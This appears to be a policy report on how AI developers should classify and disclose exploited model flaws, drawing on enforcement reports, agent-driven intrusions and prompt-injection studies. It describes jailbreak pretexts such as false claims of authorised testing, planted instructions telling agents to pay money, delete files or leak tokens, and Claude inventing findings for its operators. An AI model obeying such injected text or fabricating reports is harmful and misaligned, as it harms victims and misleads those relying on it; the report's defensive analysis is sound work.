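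| "Tech and Tariffs", Chinese posts about US trade policy (OpenAI) | One cluster of accounts, size not given | ChatGPT gave general advice on a surveillance system but no ideas for collecting the data | Little or no engagement with most posts |

Accounts are a poor unit for measuring exploitation, because a count of banned accounts gives a large operation the same weight as one person who made one bad request. For example, Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites, which had published at least 8,913 articles, to a single account belonging to a French advertising agency.

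The developer doesn't name the safeguard that failed in any of the five cases in the table. Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards after each of its cyber cases, which implies that they had weaknesses, but it doesn't say what those were.

Claude's refusals give some clues about whether a flaw was exploited. In the Central African case, Claude wouldn't name people as militants, and the operators switched to quoting anonymous sources. They also used Claude to score the radio station's staff on their articles. When Claude flagged the political weighting in the scores, they kept it but described it in neutral terms. Amazon's researchers similarly reworded a request that Fable 5 had refused. The relabelling counts as a bypass only if Anthropic had set out to prevent that kind of scoring, and an outsider can't tell whether it had.

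Harm is an unreliable guide to whether a safeguard failed. OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed articles under false names. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5 for impact, the first it had disrupted at that level. Although this was OpenAI's highest impact rating, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them creating campaign material with it. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, mentions exceptions such as fake leaked documents. But local researchers who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians produced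 much of what the operation published.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an August investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a fake think tank. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that OpenAI put this campaign at the lower end of Category Three. The model did more of the visible work than in the previous example, but the operation had less impact.

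Google's reports have a wider scope. The latest, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), came out on 16 November and covers misuse of Google's Gemini models and other companies' tools. The May edition drew on Gemini and on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response business. Mandiant investigates break-ins on victims' own networks, so Google can see harm that would never show up in a model's logs.

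But a finding about attackers' use of AI isn't necessarily about a flaw in Gemini. Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, reports that the November edition rates the overall threat at "Stage 5", which describes how much of an attack AI now carries out. In ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, says we can assume that every threat actor uses AI in some capacity. If so, the fact that an attacker used AI is almost no evidence that a developer's safeguards failed.

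Google sometimes describes how attackers approached the model. Its May edition reports that a group it tracks as UNC2814 gave the model a persona to adopt, and in November 2025 Google Threat Intelligence Group described actors using false pretexts to get past safeguards. Such descriptions partly identify a flaw. To identify it fully, a developer would also have to state which safeguard the pretext defeated and whether the pretext still works.

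### Cases about people and catalogues of flaws

CISA can add a flaw to the KEV catalogue without saying who exploited it, as it did with a PHP flaw. Developers' enforcement reports identify an actor but usually leave out the flaw.

This was already the practice in 2025. That June, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counted ten cases and attributed four of them to China. Anthropic (2025) arranged part of its August report by type of crime, with entries for a romance scam bot and a shop selling stolen card data. The contents page of OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), lists operations under names such as "Date Bait" and "Fish Food".

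Anthropic reports that the hacktivist used Claude to develop and debug an exploit that worked on at least four websites. By Anthropic's account, the exploit used a previously undocumented timing flaw in the way WordPress reinstalls itself to create an administrator account without a valid password. Anthropic does not explain what, if anything, was wrong with Claude. The hacktivist may have used a jailbreak, met no safeguard at all, or presented the work as legitimate testing of the kind Anthropic permits.

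Another entry describes a model flaw that someone clearly exploited. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated testing system, which then revealed its API keys for several companies' models. The criminal then tried much the same attack on about thirty AI companies in four days. This was real-world prompt injection, but Anthropic didn't name the vendor and filed the case under the attacker's number, so a company with a similar testing system has no flaw identifier to look up.

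A ban can therefore close a case without fixing the flaw. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February that underground services were reselling access to jailbroken commercial models. If a developer bans one customer of such a service, the others can keep using the same jailbreak. The banned person may also return. In October 2025, OpenAI described renewed activity by a probable Russian operation that it had disrupted before.

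Developers try to prevent repeats. After the Central African case, Anthropic built a system to automatically detect the operation's habits. It also added monitoring after banning a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to hunt for security flaws around the clock. These measures should help Anthropic catch similar operations, but the company doesn't say whether Claude would still answer the same requests from someone with different habits.

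Outside databases can inherit the problem. The OECD's *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026) is an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, based on news of OpenAI's August ban. The monitor files the entry as an event, so readers can't use it to find other events that involved the same flaw.

Developers have good reasons to organise reports by actor. The conversations may contain private information about customers and victims, and a precise account of how a safeguard failed could help others get past it. Companies can also have actors in common. In February, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) pointed out that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. A list of an attacker's domains and internet addresses can help several companies find the same attacker, whereas the details of one company's classifier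 may be useless to the rest.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, accept part of this defence. They agree that publishing a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would be dangerous, and they would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential. But they want researchers to be able to describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a waiting period. They also propose that an independent body publish statistics for each model on how often people find jailbreaks, how severe they are and how long fixes take. These statistics would not reveal customers' conversations or working prompts.

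That seems a good answer on privacy, but it only partly addresses the worry about teaching attackers. Some jailbreaks are complicated enough that a general description reveals little, but the description of "fix this code" was practically the whole technique. A developer could still publish a reference number, the affected models and the date someone first exploited the flaw, and withhold the description until it had a mitigation.

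Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that developers keep quiet to limit their legal liability. They cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a developer might avoid documenting its model's risks because the record could help plaintiffs prove negligence. A record organised by flaw would be especially useful to plaintiffs, since it would show when the developer learned of a weakness and how long it left it open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave infer this motive from the incentives and from unanswered reports, and they acknowledge that understaffed safety teams could also explain the silence.

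A developer can at least keep separate internal records of the actor and the flaw. It can close the actor's case when it bans the actor, but keep the flaw's record open until testers have tried the actor's prompts, and variations on them, against the repaired safeguard. If another actor uses the same technique a month later, investigators can add that case to the flaw's record.

### What the records can't show

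Open-weight models are the largest gap, since the developer has no logs from the copies that people run. OpenAI noted in its June report that China's covert operations emphasise Chinese open-weight models that the operators run themselves. Those operators probably appear in OpenAI's records only when they also use ChatGPT. The lack of enforcement reports about an open-weight model is therefore no evidence that nobody is exploiting it.

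Records for hosted models have gaps too, because some business customers have contracts under which the developer doesn't keep their conversations. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but when a new jailbreak is discovered, the developer can't search those customers' past conversations for it. If an attacker stole such a customer's API key, the attacker's conversations wouldn't be kept either.

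Even complete records cover only the part of an operation that uses the developer's model. Anthropic says it can't see what an influence campaign does once it goes live, and has to rely on public reporting and data from other companies. Criminals' own accounts of which model they used can also be wrong. Another group in Anthropic's September report, GTG-50021, sold cheap access to "Claude" and secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. If one of those customers later told the police that Claude had written their malware, they would be wrong, and Anthropic would have no record of the request.

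Better monitoring also makes a developer look worse. If two developers' models each suffer 100 bypasses a day, and one developer detects 90 of them while the other detects 10, the first appears to have nine times as many exploited flaws. A developer that improves its monitoring will likewise seem to face a sudden wave of attacks. It may also have more to report, because legal duties to report generally begin when a company becomes aware of an event. The statistics that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would have the same weakness unless each developer also published how much it monitors and what share of planted jailbreaks it catches.

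## Judging attacks carried out through AI agents

When a chatbot helps a criminal write malware, the developer's records end with the text of the answer. An agent also runs commands, opens files and sends messages, so investigators may have a log of its actions, traces on a victim's computer and a measurable loss. This evidence makes it easier to prove that an attack took place. Whether the attacker exploited a flaw in the model is a separate question that depends on who was directing the agent.

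An attacker may be the agent's user and direct it against other people, or may hijack somebody else's agent by prompt injection. An agent can also overstep with no attacker involved, doing damage that nobody, including its user, wanted.

### Attackers with agents of their own

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used the coding agent Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. The company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed that a handful of the intrusions had succeeded.

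The operators built software that split each attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude, which mostly used ordinary open-source tools for security testing. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords, and the final choice of what data to take. In Anthropic's example of one break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes.

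Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed and number of requests and on patterns of activity. It doesn't explain what it counted as a unit of work. By time alone, Claude's share of the break-in example would be about 96%, so the estimate must measure something else or include other work, such as setting up a campaign. Anthropic's records would also leave out any planning the operators did outside Claude.

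A sceptic has good reason to want more evidence. Anthropic's account names no victims and includes no prompts, internet addresses or malware samples that outsiders could check. Its September 2026 report, by contrast, publishes attackers' internet addresses for several groups. MITRE lists the campaign in its public catalogue of attackers' methods, but its description closely follows Anthropic's, so it adds little independent confirmation.

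The agent's own records need checking too. Claude often overstated its findings to the operators and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and discoveries that turned out to be public information. An investigator who reads in a log that an agent has taken over an account should therefore confirm it with the account's owner.

A confirmed break-in doesn't show whether the group exploited a flaw in Claude. In Anthropic's example, the attack exploited an ordinary vulnerability in the victim's web software. Traces on the victim's server could prove that, but they would look the same if a person had typed every command.

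The evidence about Claude comes from its conversations with the operators, who said they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude's help. The operators also left their wider purpose out of the individual tasks, and each task looked legitimate on its own. MITRE describes the personas and prompts as a way to bypass Claude's guardrails. That is probably right, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to attack people's networks and the operators had to lie to get past that training.

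Anthropic could test this by repeating the logged requests without the lie. If Claude still helped, Anthropic may permit the individual tasks, and the failure would be in the monitoring that should have connected them. Anthropic has published no such test. After the campaign, it improved its cyber classifiers and began work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier, which suggests that it saw a weakness in the monitoring as well.

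An earlier case caused clearer losses. The Japan Times (2025) reports that a single hacker used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The hacker demanded ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic called this "vibe hacking", meaning that the criminal used a coding agent to act directly on victims' networks. Humans still directed this operation closely, more so than GTG-1002's operators directed theirs.

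Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude analysed the stolen financial data to decide how much to demand, and made alarming ransom notes that appeared on victims' screens. This is hard to see as misuse of a permitted capability, because a security tester may need to break into a network but has little use for a ransom based on a real victim's accounts. So the hacker almost certainly exploited a flaw, though only the prompts would show whether the hacker bypassed a safeguard or there was none to bypass.

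### The strongest cases of 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes many more groups using similar methods. In one case, AI agents did nearly all of the work for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment not to publish it. The affiliates broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its business customers. They then copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

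One of these attackers also claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. If so, a developer could have confirmed that this person was a security researcher and still have been wrong to help. To judge a claim of "authorised testing", the developer needs to know whether the owner of the particular system being attacked gave permission.

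The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 had AI agents watch for security products that detected its malware, then alter and rebuild the malware until it was no longer detected. Professional testers sometimes need to evade detection too, with the client's consent, so a single request of this kind would be ambiguous. But the group also had the model run commands on victims' systems and collect their passwords. Logs connecting the rebuilt malware to those victims would rule out innocent testing and be good evidence that a safeguard had failed or was missing.

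GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that hunted for security flaws around the clock, is a harder case because it did two kinds of work. It tested possible exploits on its own laboratory copies of network equipment, and one automated workflow produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month. Defenders do the same kind of research, and the developer may permit it. But the group also targeted about fifty organisations and extracted student data from an education-technology company. An investigator could reasonably classify the laboratory work as misuse of a permitted capability and the theft as exploitation of a model flaw, even though one group did both with the same model. To do so, the investigator would need logs showing which commands went to the laboratory and which went to other people's machines, and Anthropic would have to explain what its rules for that model allowed.

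According to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic found that people often oversaw these attacks rather than carrying them out themselves. However, how much an agent does by itself is a poor guide to whether a flaw was involved, because a model may do hours of permitted work unattended or give forbidden help in a single reply. It is also a poor guide to harm, because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's report.

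How an attacker organises agents may be more useful to investigators. Anthropic studied 832 banned accounts and found that orchestration, rather than technical skill, now separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones. It has updated Claude's classifiers accordingly. An account that coordinates many agents against many companies deserves attention even if each request looks routine, though a legitimate testing firm might produce a similar pattern.

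### Planted instructions, and how many agents obey them

Hijacking someone else's agent fits the software definitions better, because the attacker has no permission to direct it. But people can plant instructions where an agent might read them, and nobody may ever know whether one did.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for planted instructions in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 telltale phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, and removed tutorials and other innocent matches. They confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages, including some found through two search engines for internet-connected servers.

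The largest group of these, 8,469, were meant to make AI systems produce garbage, such as random numbers. Another 4,093 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work, and 3,096 to expose bots, for example by getting any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. Only 13 were meant to steal confidential information. Nine of those targeted the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and four targeted other secrets.

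The researchers then took 100 of the instructions and had 13 models summarise the pages that contained them, with each page in four formats. The models obeyed in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or about 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models that received the page as plain text, without the markup that would have shown the instruction was hidden. In six trials the model recognised the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. The models were only summarising pages and had no tools to misuse, so the figures don't show how often a working agent would hand over a file.

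Google scanned several editions of the same archive for an account published in April 2026. It searched for known phrases, used the model Gemini to classify the intent behind each match, and had researchers review the results by hand. They mostly found pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, and attempts to keep AI systems away. The few attempts to steal data were unsophisticated. The number of malicious cases grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the growth could be from 100 cases to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

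Security companies have collected more worrying examples. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, draws on the company's records of web traffic. One page contained instructions for any agent reading it to send $5,000 to a particular PayPal account, and another had instructions for agents to delete every file on the machine they were running on. A third, an advertisement for "military glasses", contained hidden text, written for an AI advertisement checker, stating that a compliance team had already approved the ad.

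Unit 42 says attackers are "actively weaponizing" planted instructions, which sounds much like active exploitation, but it knew of no confirmed case in which they had fooled an advertisement checker in real use. It rates the severity of these instructions by what the attacker intended, partly because defenders can rarely see which ones worked.

Others have since found similar text. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the security firm Forcepoint found ten examples, with aims including fraud, deleting data and stealing API keys. Forcepoint's researcher points out that the damage depends on what the agent can do, so a browser assistant that can only summarise is low-risk. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes sites that the security company Zscaler found with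 text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks by August. Payment instructions on a page are good evidence of what its author wanted, but showing that an agent paid requires a payment record.

### Attacks on programmers' agents

Programmers' agents are more attractive targets because they often hold access tokens and can run commands. On GitHub, agents sort bug reports and review proposed changes, and almost anyone with an account can write the text they read. That text can also contain comments that GitHub's website doesn't display but agents receive.

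In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, proposed changes and comments, most from June to September 2026. They searched for any hidden text instead of particular phrases, because 116 of 123 phrase matches in an earlier trial had been false alarms, mostly coincidental wording or people discussing prompt injection. Two AI classifiers narrowed down the hidden text, software removed text that came from projects' own templates, and reviewers read each of the 5,251 remaining items.

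They confirmed 2,281 hidden texts aimed at AI. Of these, 43 were attacks, or about one attack for every 3.3 million items. They found four more attacks in the introductory files of two million popular projects. Relying on the classifiers alone would have greatly overstated the number of attacks, because only 32 of the 1,019 reviewed items that the classifiers labelled as attacks were labelled correctly.

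Of the 43 attacks, 19 tried to steal secrets and 16 tried to use the agent for a side job. One attempt to steal secrets was an apparently ordinary bug report to Google's Gemini CLI project. It contained hidden instructions for the agent that looks for duplicate reports to copy an access token to a place where it might leak. In a much smaller project, a Discord game, a user requested a new command that would also secretly award them a million points.

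When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks offline, one of the five models they tested, a small, fast one, carried out 19% of them. No attack worked once they removed the hidden comments from the text. The replay shows that some of the attacks could have worked, but not what the projects' own agents did when the text arrived.

Email is harder to study this way because outsiders can't search private mailboxes as they can the web. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) explains that hidden instructions can reach Google's assistant through the material it reads, possibly without the user typing anything. Gavish describes this as a problem that Google can't solve once and for all.

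*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July. These proofs of concept show that hijacking is possible, but not how often criminals succeed.

Criminals have succeeded with prompt injection at least a few times. The clearest case is GTG-50020's theft of API keys from the vendor's testing system, because the criminal then used the keys to continue attacking the vendor and others. Anthropic also saw several attackers use prompt injection to take API keys from AI services built on LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to different models. Attacks like these can leave evidence that a failed injection doesn't, since the provider can see that a customer's key is suddenly being used for attacks.

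### Counting attempts

CISA counts attempts as exploitation if the attacker means to succeed and the attack takes place outside research. Applying this rule to everything in these studies would be absurd, because someone who hides "do not train on this content" on a personal website isn't attacking anyone, and most of the pranks seem to be aimed at nobody in particular.

An attacker who exploits a PHP flaw sends the exploit to a target server, but one who plants a malicious instruction in a web page may wait months for an agent to visit. Until an agent does, planting the instruction looks more like preparation than an attempt. Once an agent has read the instruction, the attacker has tried to hijack that agent, even if the agent ignored the instruction.

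On that reading, the GitHub attacks are the best candidates. In 24 of the 43, the author addressed a specific agent that the project ran. Nine of those named the agent's real tools or output fields, so the author had presumably studied how the project used it. If the agent read the text, these 24 were attempts in much the same sense as the failed attacks on PHP. The other 19 addressed any coding agent or assistant that read them. They could become attempts too, but nobody can name the target product in advance.

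Counting an attempt isn't the same as finding a victim, and a developer should record the two separately.

### From planted text to a stolen file

In this invented example, a small architecture firm uses an agent that reads incoming documents and can send email. The CRA covers the agent, and the agent's developer has trained the model to ignore instructions hidden in documents. The table is based on a broad reading of CISA's phrase "malicious code" that includes such instructions.

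| Step | CISA's definition, with its rule on attempts | CRA, Article 3(42) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A researcher hides an instruction in a PDF, and a test copy of the agent obeys it | Not met, since this is a proof of concept | Not met |
| 2. A criminal puts a similar PDF on a website and waits | Probably not met, since no agent has read it | Not met |
| 3. The criminal emails the PDF to the firm, and the agent reads it but ignores the instruction | **First met**, as an attempt | Probably not met |
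| 4. The criminal sends a reworded version, and the agent obeys it and opens the payroll file | Met | **First met**, on the wording of the article |
| 5. The agent emails the payroll file to the criminal | Met | Met, now with the kind of breach that recital 68 describes |
| 6. The criminal demands money from the firm | Met | Met |

The model flaw exists from the beginning, and the researcher demonstrates it at step 1. The attack meets CISA's definition at step 3 and the CRA's at step 4, before the firm has lost anything. If the firm required an employee to approve outgoing messages, and that employee stopped the email, the attack would end at step 4. The developer could then argue that there had been no breach, but the criminal would still have exploited the flaw.

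The firm will probably discover these events in the opposite order. It receives the demand for money, finds the email that carried the payroll file, and only then looks for why the agent sent it. Both definitions require reliable evidence, so nobody can apply the label with confidence until the firm finds the reason, even though the events that justify the label happened several days earlier.

The search depends on what the firm recorded. A log of outgoing email would contain step 5 but nothing earlier, so the agent might seem to have made a mistake. To prove a hijacking, the firm also needs the documents the agent read before it acted, including any text that a person wouldn't see. With those, the developer can give the same PDF to the same version of the agent and check whether it sends the file again. If it doesn't on the first try, the PDF could still be the cause, since the agent had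 already ignored a similar instruction once.

The flaw would also need a CVE identifier, like the one EchoLeak received for a similar chain, before CISA could add it to the KEV catalogue.

### When there is no attacker

Suppose instead that nobody had sent the firm a malicious PDF. An employee asks the agent to send a client everything about a building project, and the agent attaches the payroll file because someone had saved it in the project's folder. The file has left the firm, as it did in the hijacking, so the mistake has certainly caused harm. The model probably also has a flaw, since the developer may well have trained the agent to ask before sending confidential material.

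But nobody exploited the flaw. CISA's definition requires an actor who attacks a system without its owner's permission, and the CRA's requires a malicious actor. The employee had permission, and the client did nothing. This event is better described as an incident, a broader term for something that went wrong, whether intended or not.

A hijacking and a mistake call for different responses, even if the distinction makes no difference to the staff whose salaries the client can now read. After a hijacking, the developer has to look for the attacker, warn other customers and expect the attacker to reword the instruction when the old one stops working. After a mistake like this, the firm can move the payroll file and limit what the agent may send, and no attacker will try to get around those changes. If the developer recorded both events as exploitation, it might waste time looking for an attacker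 who doesn't exist, and its count of attacks would rise whenever customers used the agent more.

The spies in GTG-1002 had a milder problem of this kind. Claude misled them by reporting passwords that didn't work, which Anthropic attributes to hallucination rather than interference. A single operation can therefore include both exploitation, in this case the group's use of Claude to attack other people, and an ordinary failure of the model. Each needs its own entry in the developer's records.

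Mistakes and hijackings can also look alike from outside. Two-thirds of the hidden texts that Nakibly and Babo found were notes that software projects had written for their own agents, such as a note that one agent had claimed a task. In ten projects, 47 of these notes recorded approvals or checks that someone had bypassed. If an agent skips a security check because another of the project's agents wrongly recorded an approval, that is an incident, but if an outsider forged the approval, the outsider exploited the agents' trust in the notes. The note could be identical in both cases, so the investigator has to find out which account posted it.

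A mistake can later become an exploited flaw. If the client realises that vague requests return confidential files and asks the firm's agent for "everything" again, hoping to get more, exploitation begins with that second request.

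## Setting the threshold and choosing who applies it

A developer may have a researcher's report, some suspicious conversations and perhaps a victim's complaint, and still be unsure whether to call a flaw exploited. Software security has yes-or-no lists and graded scales for this decision, but neither quite fits a jailbreak.

### Lists, scales and probabilities

The KEV catalogue is a yes-or-no list, which suits an administrator who only needs to know what to patch first. But it doesn't distinguish among flaws that fall short of its threshold. A jailbreak that one researcher has tried and one that thousands of people are sharing would both be missing from it.

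The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) maintains a graded alternative called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). An organisation answers a few questions about a flaw and follows a decision tree to an action. CERT/CC's *Exploitation* gives three answers to the question about exploitation. "None" means no evidence of attacks and no public proof of concept. "Public PoC" means a proof of concept is public or the method of exploitation is well known. "Active" requires shared, reliable evidence that real attackers are using the exploit, along with credible public reporting.

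Almost every model is open to some familiar trick, such as role-play, so a broad reading of "public PoC" (proof of concept) would put nearly every model at that level from the day of its release. The requirements for "active" are also hard to apply, because the evidence is usually in a developer's private logs. An earlier version of the scale ranked unshared evidence of exploitation as only a proof of concept. The current version drops that provision, so it is not obvious which level applies when a developer has caught a criminal exploiting a flaw but has told nobody.

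CERT/CC's *Gathering Information About Exploitation* says that an organisation that can reliably detect exploitation attempts may choose "active" on that basis. It also advises analysts to repeat their searches often, perhaps daily, because "none" only means that they looked in the right places and found nothing. In its SSVC guide, CISA recommends time-stamping each answer and accepts a maker's own notice as public reporting. A developer's enforcement report might therefore be enough evidence of exploitation if it named the flaw.

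The basic CVSS score leaves out exploitation, but version 4 lets users adjust the score for Exploit Maturity. CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity* lists three values: "unreported", "proof of concept" and "attacked". A flaw counts as attacked once anyone has reported an attack, successful or not, or once tools that simplify attacks exist, even privately. If an underground service sells access to a jailbroken model, the jailbreak would probably count as attacked before anyone had caught a customer using it. A complete published prompt might also count, and then "proof of concept" would hardly ever apply to a published jailbreak.

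Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper published by the US standards agency NIST, propose estimating a probability instead. They start from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates how likely it is that someone will observe exploitation of a flaw in the next 30 days. If a flaw's scores in successive 30-day periods were p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the probability that someone has already observed its exploitation is at least

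1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

with the last score scaled down if its period is shorter. One flaw in a WordPress plugin never scored above 16% in any of 20 periods, and mostly scored about 5%, but together the scores gave a 70% chance of past exploitation. The arithmetic is the same as for an attacker who keeps retrying an unreliable jailbreak.

Mell and Spring acknowledge that the method has an unknown margin of error, and that it could amplify small errors if the periods aren't independent. The method also doesn't replace a list of known cases. Even at a 10% cut-off, it picked out no more than 60% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, because there are so many low-probability flaws that attackers inevitably exploit some of them.

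Nobody can currently make the same calculation for jailbreaks. EPSS is trained on data from sensors that security companies run for their customers, and most jailbreaks have neither a CVE identifier nor any outside sensor that could detect them. But the proposal's principle that the cut-off depends on the purpose would also apply to jailbreaks. Mell and Spring suggest that a probability of 10% could be enough to review a flaw for inclusion in a list, while they generally use 99.99% for a "high" probability.

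### What a mistake costs

A developer that declares a flaw exploited when it isn't raises a false alarm, and one that stays silent when it is misses a case. Let C_false and C_miss be the costs of these mistakes, and *p* the probability that someone hostile has exploited the flaw. Declaring has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false, and staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Declaring is therefore the cheaper choice when

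*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should declare a flaw actively exploited when the probability of active exploitation is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

The threshold depends on what "declaring" involves. Suppose that sending other developers a confidential warning takes $10,000 of staff time and would prevent $1 million of damage if criminals are using the jailbreak. A false alarm then costs $10,000, and a miss costs $990,000, which is the damage minus the cost of the warning. The threshold is therefore a 1% probability that criminals are using the jailbreak.

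Now suppose that a public recall, in which the developer withdraws the model from everyone, would cost customers $8 million in lost work and prevent $10 million of damage. A false alarm would cost $8 million. Missing a real case would cost a net $2 million, because the recall that prevented the damage would also have cost customers $8 million, and these two costs put the threshold at 80%.

If the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that someone has exploited the flaw, it should send the warning and leave the model running. The decision would be the same at 5% or 60%, so a rough guess is enough.

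The thresholds can change while the developer investigates. If a new classifier leaves only $1 million of damage for a recall to prevent, an $8 million recall isn't worth the cost, even if exploitation is certain.

Very large harms, by contrast, lower the threshold for a recall. If a jailbreak could contribute to $10 billion of damage that a recall would prevent, the threshold falls below 0.1%. This is roughly the argument for acting as quickly as the US government did on Fable 5. A severity scale can help estimate the harm. But when the threshold is that low, the decision depends almost entirely on this estimate, so whoever orders the recall should be able to defend it.

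### A ladder for model flaws

The ladder below combines the software scales with the kinds of evidence available for AI models. No agency or developer has adopted it.

| Level | Evidence needed | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | The developer or an independent tester has reproduced the bypass on a named model version | Start work on a mitigation, search the logs, and warn other developers who may have the same flaw |
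| Circulating | A working prompt, or a description good enough to recreate it, is available to people the finder doesn't control | Speed up the mitigation and repeat the log search daily |
| Attempted by a hostile actor | Someone with an evident harmful purpose has tried the technique and failed | Investigate that account and any linked to it, and test variations of the prompt |
| Successful bypass by a hostile actor | Someone with an evident harmful purpose has used the technique to get help that the safeguard should have stopped | Record the flaw as actively exploited and check for reporting duties |
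| Harm traced to the bypass | Evidence from a victim matches the model's output or an agent's actions | Help the victims and reconsider restricting the model |

Each level has its own response, because a distinction that doesn't change what anyone does serves little purpose. CERT/CC learned this from an early SSVC decision tree, which had 225 rows but only four possible outcomes. Analysts spent time gathering evidence for distinctions that didn't affect the final decision.

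The levels measure evidence that a flaw has been used, not how dangerous it is. A flaw can skip levels, since a criminal may discover a jailbreak before any researcher does.

A model flaw should probably count as exploited once a hostile actor has used it to bypass a safeguard. CISA's rule for software would also count failed attempts, but people can try jailbreaks with almost no effort, and a refusal shows that the safeguard worked at least that time. Requiring harm traced to the model would be too strict, because investigators may never make that connection. Failed attempts are still worth recording as near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which studies reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treats near-miss reporting as one of the main design choices for AI.

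Suppose a researcher reports on 2 March that a jailbreak using a long fictional story gets a hosted model to write password-stealing malware. The developer reproduces it in 6 of 20 tries, so the flaw now counts as *demonstrated*. The developer estimates a 5% chance that criminals have already used it. This is above the 1% threshold for a confidential warning, so the developer alerts two competitors whose models might have the same weakness.

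On 5 March someone posts the full prompt on a public forum. The flaw is now *circulating*, and the developer raises its estimate to 30%. It keeps the model available and the next day adds a classifier that blocks most versions of the story. On 9 March a customer sends the story thirty times and is refused every time. The same customer has also pasted in a list of stolen passwords, so a hostile actor has *attempted* to exploit the flaw.

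Two days later, the developer searches older logs and finds that another customer obtained the malware on 27 February and asked for help sending it to a hotel chain's staff. This is a *successful bypass*, and the developer records that exploitation began by 27 February and that it found out on 11 March. On 20 March, the hotel chain sends the developer malware from its own computers. It matches the code in the conversation, so the developer has *traced harm* to the bypass.

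Without logs, the developer would probably have had nothing beyond "circulating" until the hotel's sample arrived. Even then, it couldn't have matched the sample to a conversation.

### Who gains from which answer

The cost rule works well only if whoever applies it counts everyone's losses. A developer loses customers and goodwill when it raises a false alarm, but victims bear much of the loss from a miss. If a miss causes nine times as much loss as a false alarm, and the developer bears only a tenth of the loss from the miss, its own threshold rises from 10% to about 53%. A developer that honestly applies the rule to its own losses could therefore fail to declare cases that it should.

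Reputation and liability add to the problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that developers like to boast that their models withstand outside testing, and that they grade jailbreaks themselves, often using private rubrics. A developer can also ignore a report. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

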